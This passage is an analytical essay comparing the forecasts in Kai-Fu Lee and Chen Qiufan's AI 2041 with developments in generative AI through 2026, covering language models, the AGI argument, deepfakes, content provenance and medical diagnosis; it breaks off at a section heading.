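# AI 2041 by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan: its forecasts compared with the rise of generative AI

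## How the book was made and what it set out to forecast

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* is a book of forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee and the science fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Chen wrote ten short stories set in 2041, and Lee followed each with an essay on the technology in it. Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the book on 14 September 2021. Fourteen months later, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures, sound, video or code on request) came into wide public use. The book is therefore a fairly full record of what one well-placed insider expected of AI just before then.

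### The authors and the editions

Lee did doctoral research on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University, held senior jobs at Apple, SGI and Microsoft, and ran Google China from 2005 to 2009. He then started Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm, and wrote *AI Superpowers* (2018), about the competition between the United States and China. In 2023 he founded 01.AI, a start-up that builds generative AI.

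Chen worked in technology for more than ten years, including time at Google, where he and Lee were colleagues. His best-known novel is *Waste Tide*. Hernandez recounts in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment* that in 2019, before this book, Chen won a Chinese literary competition whose judges included an AI. He co-wrote the winning story with a program that Lee had developed and trained on Chen's prose.

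Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, and four translators put them into English; Lee wrote his essays in English. The March 2024 paperback has a new foreword, which Lee wrote in mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release. The introductions are older than the foreword. *KI 2041*, the German edition (Lee and Chen, 2022), includes Lee's introduction but not the foreword, so the forecasting rules in that introduction belong to the original book.

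### From technology map to story

Lee wanted stories that used only technologies he thought likely to exist within twenty years, and he called the result "scientific fiction". In a summary of *AI 2041* for the Next Big Idea Club, he complained that science fiction too often depends on impossible things such as time travel and self-conscious robots.

Work on *AI 2041* began with what Lee and Chen call a "technology map". For each technology, Lee estimated when it would mature, how long developers would need to gather data and improve the AI, and how easily companies in a given industry could turn it into a product. He then allowed for possible obstacles such as regulation, and noted conflicts that might make a good plot. Chen used the map to invent the people, places and events, and Lee wrote his essay last. Lee, Chen and their team also read recent research papers, talked to specialists,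 visited AI companies and took part in a World Economic Forum workshop. To imagine how people would react, they looked at how earlier generations had responded to upheavals of similar size.

So the technology came before the plot. This matters for checking the book's forecasts, because a plot may depend on events that Lee did not put a probability on, such as a government repealing a law or a villain building a bomb.

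His introduction has three rules for what could go on the map:

- The stories use technologies with a "greater than 80-percent likelihood" of arriving by 2041.
- Lee avoids "speculative predictions about fundamental breakthroughs".
- He mostly extrapolates from technologies that already exist and asks where else people will apply them. By his estimate AI had reached less than 10 percent of industries, which left a great deal of room.

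Lee adds that he may have overestimated or underestimated some of the technologies. The 80 percent figure covers them as a group, though he sometimes gives it for a single one. According to *AI 2041*, a reader's long summary on tianpan.co, he gives an 80 percent chance of a working quantum computer with 4,000 logical (error-corrected) qubits by 2041.

The second rule, which leaves out breakthroughs, is cautious only when the forecast is that something will exist, since a breakthrough would just make it arrive sooner. A forecast that AI will still lack some ability in 2041 in effect assumes that no breakthrough will provide it.

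The ten stories are ordered roughly from basic to advanced technology, and the later ones deal more with social and political questions. The table combines Lee and Chen's list of contents with the story summaries in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* and tianpan.co.

| Story | Place | Technology | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Elephant | Mumbai | Deep learning, big data | Insurers adjust prices continuously from a family's personal data |
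| Gods Behind the Masks | Lagos | Computer vision, deepfakes (realistic faked video) | Fakes good enough to sway a population |
| Twin Sparrows | South Korea | Language processing, GPT-3 | Every child has a talking AI tutor |
| Contactless Love | Shanghai | AI in healthcare, robots | Digital health data, much faster drug discovery, robots in homes |
| My Haunting Idol | Tokyo | Virtual and augmented reality | Simulated scenes blend into real ones |
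| The Holy Driver | Colombo | Autonomous vehicles, smart cities | Cars drive themselves; remote human drivers step in during emergencies |
| Quantum Genocide | Iceland and elsewhere in Europe | Quantum computers, autonomous weapons | Quantum machines break Bitcoin's encryption; cheap drones kill without a human decision |
| The Job Savior | United States | Automation of work | Routine jobs disappear and retraining becomes an industry |
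| Isle of Happiness | Island near Qatar | Personal data, privacy technology | AI tailors daily life to each person, but happiness remains hard to measure |
| Dreaming of Plenitude | Australia | Economics of abundance | Necessities become almost free and money changes its role |

### "The Golden Elephant" as a worked example

The first story shows how the two halves of a chapter fit together. Nayana, a tenth-grader in Mumbai, learns that her mother has bought a half-price policy from Ganesh Insurance. In exchange, the family shares its personal data and installs a set of apps. The premium changes with the family's behaviour, and at first the program works as its makers promised. Nayana's father gives up smoking and stops zigzagging through traffic, her grandparents remember their medicine, and everyone keeps sweets away from her eight-year-old brother because they now raise the premium.

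Then Nayana falls for a classmate, Sahej. Whenever she opens his page or looks for a present for him, an app interrupts with a ridiculous recommendation or a page fails to load. Her mother sees the premium rising. Sahej turns out to be a Dalit, from the group at the bottom of India's old caste hierarchy. The school hides his surname, and Nayana asks how the AI could know his caste. In Chen's *The Golden Elephant* (2021), Sahej answers that it doesn't know and doesn't need to: "All it needs is its users' history."

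That answer relies on deep learning, which Lee's essay goes on to explain. A deep-learning system is an artificial neural network with many layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights and passes the results to the next. During training, a computer runs many past cases through the network, measures how far the output is from a chosen target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network also predicts well for cases that were not in the training data. People choose the data and the objective function, the quantity that training raises or lowers, but they don't write rules for the network.

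Ganesh's objective is the lowest possible premium. Suppose the data omit caste but include addresses, spending, medical records and contacts. If those correlate with caste, and caste correlates with poverty or illness, a network that predicts insurance claims will in practice separate Dalit families from others. Deleting the surname changes very little. Chen doesn't explain why a friendship should make a claim more likely. The closest he comes is Sahej's remark that anyone who approaches Dharavi, the slum district on the way to his home, gets a flood of alerts about disease and bad water.

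Lee calls the result an externality, a harm that follows when a system pursues one narrow goal and ignores everything else. He saw the same fault in the social media of 2021. Video platforms, he told Ian Bremmer in GZERO Media's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, are "not optimizing our want, they're optimizing our minutes spent". The story needs no new science, because its insurance program is essentially one of those recommendation systems in a new industry. That makes it a good example of the third rule.

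It also shows how the book pictures AI in general. Ganesh has separate apps for premiums, investments, household goods, local discounts, lifestyle advice and fortune-telling. They share data, but each does one job, and when Nayana types a plain question into the fortune-telling app, she gets a message about insufficient data. This is single-domain AI, which developers train for one task on data from that task. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from the book, Lee (2021) attributes AI's power to its ability to improve with more data and far exceed people on "single-domain tasks". That was a fair description of most commercial AI at the time. In 2024, Lee told the Economic Club of New York that AI had long been held back by the need to retrain it for every domain. Much of what he had expected AI to be unable to do depended on the assumption that it would remain single-domain.

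### The reviews and the hopeful tone

Critics liked the idea of the book better than some of its stories. Wolfe, in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, was at first sceptical of pairing fiction with "science fact" essays. He came round to it, partly because Lee writes well and the book keeps strictly to its subject. But he found that Chen's scenarios sometimes slide into exposition hardly distinguishable from Lee's commentary. He also thought that "The Holy Driver", which introduces Lee's case for autonomous cars, gets its excitement from a human driver who takes over from the AI and foils a terrorist attack with film-chase manoeuvres. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, similarly complained that Chen tells where he should show.

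Reviewers criticized the tone more heavily. Hernandez called the book AI boosterism and said another writer would have presented many of its details as nightmares. In the last story, for example, an algorithm scores people's compassion through a wristband, and the scores affect their job prospects. People soon corrupt the system, which Lee and Chen attribute to a design flaw that human virtue will overcome. Robbins credited Lee with raising privacy violations, deepfakes, inequality and autonomous weapons, but said the book lacked any serious treatment of corrupt rulers who use AI to entrench themselves.

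Lee and Chen chose a hopeful tone on purpose. Lee argued that most people learn about AI from science fiction, news reports that favour accidents and scandals, and famous people who are not experts, and so fear it more than the facts warrant. He wanted to be balanced but also "constructive and hopeful". Chen wanted to avoid stories in which AI makes the future irrevocably bleak, and to imagine "a future that we would like to live in".

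These are respectable reasons for writing a book, but they fit poorly with the 80-percent rule. A likely future may not be one Lee and Chen would like to live in, so stories that must be both likely and desirable are not a neutral sample of what is probable. I expect this to distort the forecasts about harms and remedies more than those about what machines can do. Lee also cites the $3 billion in technology investments he has managed as a reason to trust his judgement, but an investor in AI stands to gain from other people's optimism about it.

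### How fast the authors thought AI was moving

In his introduction, Chen quotes Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lee's version is that people expect too much in five years and too little in twenty.

In 2021 Kai-Fu Lee thought AI was "at a tipping point". For most of his forty years in the field, it had stayed in universities. Since then the computing power available for AI experiments had grown about a trillion times and storage had become fifteen million times cheaper, which made deep learning practical. His evidence was what AI had done in the previous five years. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, other systems beat champions at poker and the video game *Dota 2*, and in 2020 AI solved protein folding, a fifty-year-old problem in biology.

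Lee saw AI as having moved in waves, from internet companies to business, then to machine perception, then to vehicles and robots. He expected it mostly to keep spreading, into industries it had not yet reached. He therefore claimed that "even with few or no breakthroughs" AI would have a profound effect. The forecast was bold about adoption but did not depend on new science. A reader who took it at face value would have expected the surprises of the 2020s to come from familiar methods reaching hospitals, factories and roads, rather than from a change in what a single AI system could do.

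### How to score a forecast for 2041

A forecast that something will exist by 2041 can be proved right at any time before then, but it cannot be proved wrong until 2041 is over. The opposite is true of a forecast that something will not exist by 2041. Of the forecasts settled by December 2026, then, all of the first kind are hits and all of the second kind are misses. A simple count would make Lee look good at predicting what AI would do and poor at predicting what it would not do, even if he had judged both equally well.

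Forecasts that came true early are also hard to score. A technology that Lee expected around 2040 and that appeared in 2023 counts as a hit, although he misjudged the pace by seventeen years. There is more to check when he gives an order of events, as in healthcare, where he expected radiology, pathology and drug discovery to change first and general practitioners' diagnosis to change later, one disease at a time. Other forecasts can't be checked. Lee writes that AI will "eventually" know people better than they know themselves, but he gives neither a date nor a way to measure it.

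Forecasting that a technology will exist is also different from forecasting that it will be widely used. A machine may work in one city or laboratory in 2026 and still be rare in 2041. The distinction matters because Lee's technology map covered products as well as inventions.

If each forecast had exactly the threshold's 80 percent chance of coming true, about one in five would miss. For ten independent forecasts, one from each story, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so a couple of misses would not count against the forecasts. Five or more would, because that happens only about 3 percent of the time. But Lee's forecasts are not independent. Nearly all of them rest on the same estimate of how fast AI would improve and the same idea of how it works, so a mistake in either would make many of them wrong together.

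## Language models and general intelligence

The third chapter of *AI 2041* comes closest to describing the AI people now use. Its story, "Twin Sparrows", is about children who grow up with talking AI tutors, and Lee's commentary explains GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A large language model is a network that learns to predict text and can then do many different tasks. Lee had picked out the technology behind ChatGPT more than a year before its release. His commentary also argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Lee takes to mean AI that matches human intelligence in every way) will not exist by 2041, and it lists abilities that he thought AI was a long way from having.

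### The tutors in "Twin Sparrows"

Mind Matters' *What If Your Schooling Meant an AI Telling You What To Do?* (2021) recounts the plot of a story in *AI 2041* about twin boys who lose their parents in a car crash. At age three, they arrive at Fountainhead Academy in South Korea, where every child designs an AI companion. Golden Sparrow, who is competitive, makes a superhero called Atoman, which turns his lessons into games with rewards. Silver Sparrow, a withdrawn boy with a gift for art, eventually makes Solaris, which looks like an amoeba. A diagnostic program analyzes Silver Sparrow's eyes, face, voice and movements and gives an 88.14 percent probability that he has Asperger's syndrome. The head of the academy, Mama Kim, then adapts his teaching.

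Two very different families adopt the boys. The Paks keep upgrading Atoman to push Golden Sparrow harder, and the program uses an artificial girl student to motivate him. He excels at mathematics but gets worse at dealing with people. Silver Sparrow's parents treat the technology as one part of his upbringing, and he learns empathy. Pushing Golden Sparrow to perform causes the same kind of problem as the insurance program's focus on the premium in "The Golden Elephant."

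Lee's commentary is more optimistic. An AI tutor can set each child's pace, and it can turn a mathematics problem into one about basketball for a child who likes basketball. Lee reserves three "roles AI cannot play" for human teachers: clarifying when a student is confused, confronting when the student is complacent, and comforting when the student is frustrated. Chatbots now routinely clarify, and they will challenge a lazy answer if a teacher sets them up to do so, but there is still much doubt about whether they can comfort a frustrated student.

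AI tutors appeared well before 2041. Khan Academy, an online school, began testing one built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, and in his foreword of that year Lee cited the chatbot Pi as a step towards the companions in the story. Whether every child will have such a tutor by 2041 is still an open question about adoption.

### How GPT-3 learned from text

Most deep learning before GPT-3 needed people to label the data, for example by marking which photographs showed a dog. Self-supervised training needs no such labels because the text already contains the answers. Given "The twins had not met for three", the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the real next word, "years". A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives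 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss and repeats the process over hundreds of billions of words.

A network has to learn a great deal to predict the next word well, even though the task sounds trivial. For example, being able to add helps it predict the word after "seventeen plus five is". Lee told the Economic Club of New York in 2024 that predicting the next word had "forced AI to build up its own intelligence".

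GPT-3 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the words before it, and puts more weight on the words whose keys match better. The weight on word *j* is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ the key of word *j*, and *d* the length of the lists. The network then takes the weighted average of the values. In "The boy hid the robot because it frightened him", a trained network can put most of the weight for "it" on "robot". GPT-3 has 96 such layers. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits modern chips and is a large part of why developers could make the networks so big.

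### What Lee credited GPT-3 with

Lee thought GPT-3 was impressive but unreliable. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades* (2021), he told Noema magazine's editor, Gardels, that such systems had mastered some notion of context, though not in the way people do. He said their answers would be as good as his own or better much of the time, but would sometimes be "just nonsense".

Lee's commentary pictures a "GPT-23" twenty years on that will have read every word ever written, watched every video ever made and built its own model of the world. People will only need to ask it the right questions. This bold forecast fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. A system with its own model of the world and all recorded knowledge would seem well equipped to reason about causes, yet Lee said GPT-3 was bad at causal reasoning. Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, a reader's notes on the book, lists the weaknesses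 he named as causal reasoning, abstract thinking, explanatory statements, common sense and intentional creativity.

The list was fair for 2021. In August 2020 two prominent critics, Davis and Marcus, gave GPT-3 157 common-sense tests, using about 80 distinct examples. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) tested the model with standard psychology experiments. GPT-3 matched or beat people on problems told as short stories, and beat them at a gambling task in which the player must learn which option pays best. But small changes to the stories could make its answers badly wrong, and it failed "miserably" at causal reasoning.

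People disagreed about whether these were lasting limits. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* tested GPT-3 on examples that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's failings, and GPT-3 handled all of them well. Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's GPT-3 failures on a newer version of GPT-3. He reports in *My Bet* that it could count trophies and cookies but still lost track of a set of keys left in a pub. A few examples prove little, but both times a newer model of the same general type did better on the critics' old questions, which was evidence against the failures being permanent.

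### The platform forecast

Lee also expected an evolved GPT-3 to become a platform on which other companies build products, much like an operating system. The 2023 foreword quotes his forecast that such a platform's growth could be self-reinforcing as "tens of thousands of smart developers" built apps on it, and adds that this has happened.

Lee's forecast about apps built on GPT-3 has come true, but much of it had happened before the book came out. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (25 March 2021) reported that more than 300 applications and "tens of thousands of developers" were already using the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Lee was therefore giving the existing number. His actual prediction, that the apps would become much better and feed further growth, was right but not very risky. He also expected ordinary people to encounter the model through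 other companies' products, but it was OpenAI's own chat window that brought in the public. According to Lee and Chen's foreword, ChatGPT had 100 million users within months.

### The argument from a dozen breakthroughs

Lee's case against AGI by 2041 takes up a single paragraph, which readers have copied out in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*. It has four steps:

1. Researchers have made little progress on modelling creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking (working out what would have happened if something had been different), emotions and consciousness.
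2. Solving these problems will probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning".
3. The field has had one great breakthrough in more than sixty years.
4. A dozen in the next twenty years is therefore unlikely.

One event is very little evidence for a rate, but twelve or more breakthroughs in twenty years would be unlikely even at a much higher rate than one in sixty years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate of one in sixty years, twenty years should bring a third of a breakthrough on average, and the chance of twelve or more is about three in a quadrillion. A much more generous count includes both deep learning, which won over the field of computer vision around 2012, and the transformer of 2017, which Lee's 2023 foreword calls a breakthrough. Two in the nine years before the book would mean an average of 4.4 in twenty years, and the chance of at least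 twelve would still be only about 0.2 percent.

If AGI needed a dozen breakthroughs, Lee would have been right to doubt it at either rate. Breakthroughs could also come faster, especially if AI began to do research itself, but the conclusion depends far more on the assumption that twelve are needed. If AGI needed only one more, the chance of it coming within twenty years would be 28 percent at Lee's rate and 99 percent at the generous one.

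Lee doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. It seems to come from his list of unsolved problems, on the assumption that each needs at least one invention of its own. That assumption would follow from single-domain AI, where a new ability requires a new system with new data, but GPT-3 had already cast doubt on it. Amodei says in *Dario Amodei Press Statement OpenAI* that OpenAI set out to build a language model ten times larger than any before it, and a new capability emerged. This was few-shot learning, in which a user describes a task in words or gives a handful of examples and the model carries it out. Earlier models had needed retraining on thousands of examples, but GPT-3 could do these tasks without anyone inventing a separate method for each.

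Lee told Gardels that self-supervised systems get "better and better" with more data and computing power. But he also said that AI might never reach true AGI unless researchers found a way to make it smarter without simply adding more of both. I think the crux was whether scaling gives a network new abilities or only improves the ones it has. The list of missing abilities may shrink without a dozen inventions if scaling adds new ones, but otherwise it stays long.

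### What happened to the missing abilities

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a descendant of GPT-3 trained further on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was far better at exams, programming and explaining its answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries many lines of reasoning, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

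Lee's argument overestimated how much separate invention was needed. If reasoning models count as one of the dozen breakthroughs, which is a reasonable way to count, then a single breakthrough improved several of the listed abilities together, three years after the book. If they don't count, AI acquired those abilities without a breakthrough.

Reasoning is the clearest case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations, unless P equals NP. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes this result and a second, that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. By the count in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), mathematicians and AI systems had settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed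 open problems in six months, more than in all of 1992–2025.

Creativity is harder to judge, but in mathematics AI now shows it by any ordinary standard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. For the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, which take more persistence than imagination to find, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Whether AI has the "intentional" creativity that Lee had in mind depends on whether it intends anything. In art and fiction, people also disagree about what would count as evidence of creativity.

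Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tests strategic thinking directly but narrowly. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. The tasks required planning under uncertainty, so the result is good evidence against Lee's statement at the Computer History Museum in October 2021 that AI "is not strategic or creative". It is weaker evidence about running a company or a foreign policy, where feedback takes years and other people react to the plan.

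The same experiments are relevant to **counterfactual thinking**, because designing a test requires working out what the result would be if the hypothesis were false. Models that do this well have at least a working form of the ability, and GPT-3's failures in 2022 are no longer typical of the best models.

That leaves **emotions and consciousness**. Lee meant having feelings, not just recognizing them in text and responding suitably, which AI can do. In *2041 envisioned*, an interview with the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, he said that however well bots imitate people, inside they are "just matching patterns without self-awareness, emotion or connection". There is no agreed test of whether he is right, and better performance doesn't settle the question, because Lee allowed from the start that bots could imitate people very well.

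This is one reason why the AGI forecast remains open even though the argument for it has fared badly. By Lee's definition, a single important gap is enough to rule out AGI. If matching human intelligence "in every way" includes having feelings, his forecast could hold despite almost any achievement. If it covers only what a system can do, the forecast could fail well before 2041, and the results of 2026 make that much more likely than it looked in 2021. In the same paragraph, Lee also forecast that people would still handle many existing tasks much better than deep learning in 2041. That forecast is easier to check, but its deadline is also fifteen years away.

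### What Lee and Chen said afterwards

Lee's 2023 foreword divides the history of AI into two periods. In AI 1.0, models worked in a single domain, needed laborious human labelling and tended to be brittle. In AI 2.0, one general model learns from vast amounts of text and other data without human labels and then does a broad range of tasks. Lee dates the shift to Google's transformer paper of 2017, four years before *AI 2041*. He had already described the main ingredients of AI 2.0 accurately in the book's third chapter, but treated them mainly as progress in language processing, one technology among many.

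In the foreword, Lee writes that he knew something momentous was coming but not "how explosive it would be". He claims success for his platform forecast and his warning about confident wrong answers. He says that "we have not yet attained" AGI, since the models cannot do everything people can. But he doesn't mention the dozen breakthroughs or say whether he still thought AGI unlikely by 2041, and he says very little about the limits he had expected of GPT-3.

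In 2018 Lee had written that AGI was still decades away. In 2023 he made a stronger claim to TIME than in the foreword, saying that "by some measures, we've already achieved it" and that by others it was within grasp. The difference is partly one of definition, since TIME took AGI to mean a technology that does most cognitive tasks better than a human, a less demanding standard than matching people in every way. Lee had also just founded 01.AI, which gave him a commercial interest in the stronger claim.

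In November 2023, Chen told Qu and Liu (2023), in *Sci-Fi Luminary Chen Qiufan on AI and Chinese Literature Abroad*, that AI was evolving surprisingly fast compared with the book. He called the book's predictions "rational, linear projections based on reality", although he said they were based partly on the exponential growth of computing power. He and Lee had allowed for much faster computers, but had made less allowance for what a single model might learn to do with them.

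In *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, Lee said he had not expected transformer scaling and reinforcement learning to go so far. He predicted that AI would do Nobel-level work within three to four years. That year he still held that AI lacked intuitive creativity, a narrower reservation than the one he had published in 2021. He also still saw a role for breakthroughs, and advised new doctoral students either to join a company with enough computing power or to invent the successor to the transformer.

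## Faked video, medical diagnosis and driverless cars

Lee underestimated how much one general model would learn to do, and this affected more than his chapter on language. *AI 2041* also forecasts faked video that nobody can spot by eye, AI that diagnoses better than nearly all doctors, and cars that need no driver. Lee explained how he expected each to come about, so readers can check his reasoning as well as his forecasts.

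### Faked video and the GAN

In "Gods Behind the Masks", a client recruits a young video producer in Lagos to make an undetectable deepfake. Lee's commentary, as quoted by readers on Goodreads, forecasts a future in which "everything digital can be forged", including security camera footage and video evidence in court.

Lee wrote that deepfakes are built on generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of networks trained against each other. One network, the forger, turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture *G*(*z*). The other, the detective, takes real and forged pictures and estimates the probability *D* that each is real. Training adjusts the detective to raise the average of log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), where *x* is a real picture, and adjusts the forger to lower it. In theory, training ends when the forgeries have the same distribution as real pictures, and the detective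 can do no better than give every picture a 50 percent probability of being real.

This gave Lee good reason to doubt that detection would ever be complete. Forgers can train their systems against any improved detector. According to the book-summary service getAbstract, Lee and Chen expected that by 2041 "anti-deepfake software" would serve much the same purpose as antivirus software does today.

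### The change to diffusion models

Most of today's picture and video generators are diffusion models, which have no detective network. During training, a program mixes random noise *ε* into a real picture *x* to get √*a*·*x* + √(1 − *a*)·*ε*, where *a* is close to 1 for a little noise and close to 0 for a lot. The network predicts the noise from the result, and training reduces the squared error of its prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, until a picture is left.

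A diffusion network has the same task throughout training, whereas each half of a GAN trains against the other half, which keeps changing. GAN training often breaks down, or the generator ends up making only a few kinds of picture that fool the other half. Diffusion is slower at producing pictures because each one needs many passes through the network.

Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* in May 2021, four months before *AI 2041*. They compared models by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, as measured by an image-recognition network. Lower scores are better. At 256 by 256 pixels their model scored 4.59, against 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN, and at 128 by 128 it scored 2.97 against 6.02. It could match the GAN with as few as 25 passes per picture. The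 method Lee described was already losing its lead, though he could hardly have rewritten a chapter about video around a new paper on still pictures.

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that draws what a user describes in words, followed in April 2022. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, came out that August. It compresses a picture into 48 times fewer numbers and runs the diffusion on those, so it works on a home computer with a good graphics card. OpenAI's Sora (February 2024) applied diffusion to blocks of video, and Google's Veo 3 (May 2025) added matching speech and sound. In his 2023 foreword, Lee calls the picture apps of 2022 "the first rumblings" of the new era but doesn't mention that the underlying method had changed.

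The producer in the story is a skilled professional, but by 2026 making a convincing fake required little more than a typed description. Some of Lee's examples have already happened. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, because the plaintiffs had submitted faked video as evidence. Lee correctly predicted what forgers would be able to do, but he was wrong about the method, and if he meant 2041, his date was much too late.

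### Fakes in the 2026 midterms

It is harder to establish whether fakes can sway a population, as they threaten to in the Lagos story. American campaigns do use the technology. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, puts the spending at more than 3,000 times that of 2024. That implies a small base in 2024, at most about $62,000. About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

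By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Some were harmless substitutes for stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. More than 70 percent of the videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws.

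These figures measure what campaigns bought but not how many voters believed a fake or changed their vote because of one. They are therefore much stronger evidence for Lee's forecast that fakes would enter politics than for his 2023 warning that AI would dwarf earlier election interference.

### Authentication at capture

Lee saw one way to stop deepfakes completely. Every camera and phone would use a blockchain (a shared record that nobody can secretly alter) to authenticate each picture as it was taken, and websites would refuse pictures without that proof. He said this would not arrive by 2041 because every device would have to take part and blockchains were too slow.

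The second reason no longer matters much. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, has a standard that doesn't need a blockchain. The camera computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In October 2023, Leica sold the first camera with this feature, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed every photo from their camera app since 2025.

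Lee's first reason still holds. A missing signature is suspicious only if nearly every device signs, and a great many older phones and cameras do not. Websites also discard signing data. When The Washington Post uploaded a labelled Sora video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. Signatures can also mislead. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken, and any signing camera will add a valid signature to a photograph of a faked picture on a screen.

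A California law will require makers of new cameras and phones to offer such marking from 2028, but only as an option for the user. Lee will probably be right about 2041. A single advance in AI could prove his AGI forecast wrong, but this forecast depends on billions of people replacing their devices and on platforms agreeing to check the marks.

### Diagnosis "one disease at a time"

In *"AI 2041" Co-Author Kai-Fu Lee Talks About AI's Sweeping Future* (Flannery, 2021), Lee called "Contactless Love" the most important of the ten stories because it shows what AI can do for healthcare. In the book, he expects diagnostic AI to "exceed all but the best doctors" within twenty years. It would come first in radiology, pathology and eye disease, fields that rely on images. AI for general practitioners would follow, "one disease at a time", until it covered everything. Doctors would use it as a tool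 at first, and most would eventually approve its diagnoses routinely.

The order follows from single-domain AI. If each disease needs its own system, each also needs its own collection of cases, and general practice covers the most diseases. Lee therefore put his hopes in digitizing scans, blood tests, genomes and data from wearable devices. According to Principus, he attributed the failure of IBM's Watson in medicine to a lack of real data on patients, treatments and outcomes.

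Language models instead learned from text that included textbooks and case reports, so they could discuss thousands of diseases without a separate training set for each. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, tested them on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI read a few sentences about the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before making a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, in which OpenAI's o3 model simulated a panel of doctors, was right about 80 percent of the time and spent about $2,400 a case on tests. Twenty-one practising American and British doctors averaged 20 percent accuracy and spent about $2,960 a case.

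The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and few patients in an ordinary general practice have diseases that rare. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health, examined everyday practice across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of likely mistakes. They made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards.

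Lee also expected AI to serve patients who had no doctor available, but the evidence for this is less encouraging. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a good score on written cases clearly isn't enough to show that a model can help patients.

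Lee was therefore wrong to forecast that AI would reach general practice "one disease at a time". He seems to have dropped that idea by 2023. The foreword describes a single AI 2.0 system that takes in all of a patient's data and produces a diagnosis and treatment plan "superior to a team of specialists". It also repeats the earlier forecast that strong regulation and compulsory human oversight will remain, "at least at first", which has held up well.

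### Radiologists and new drugs

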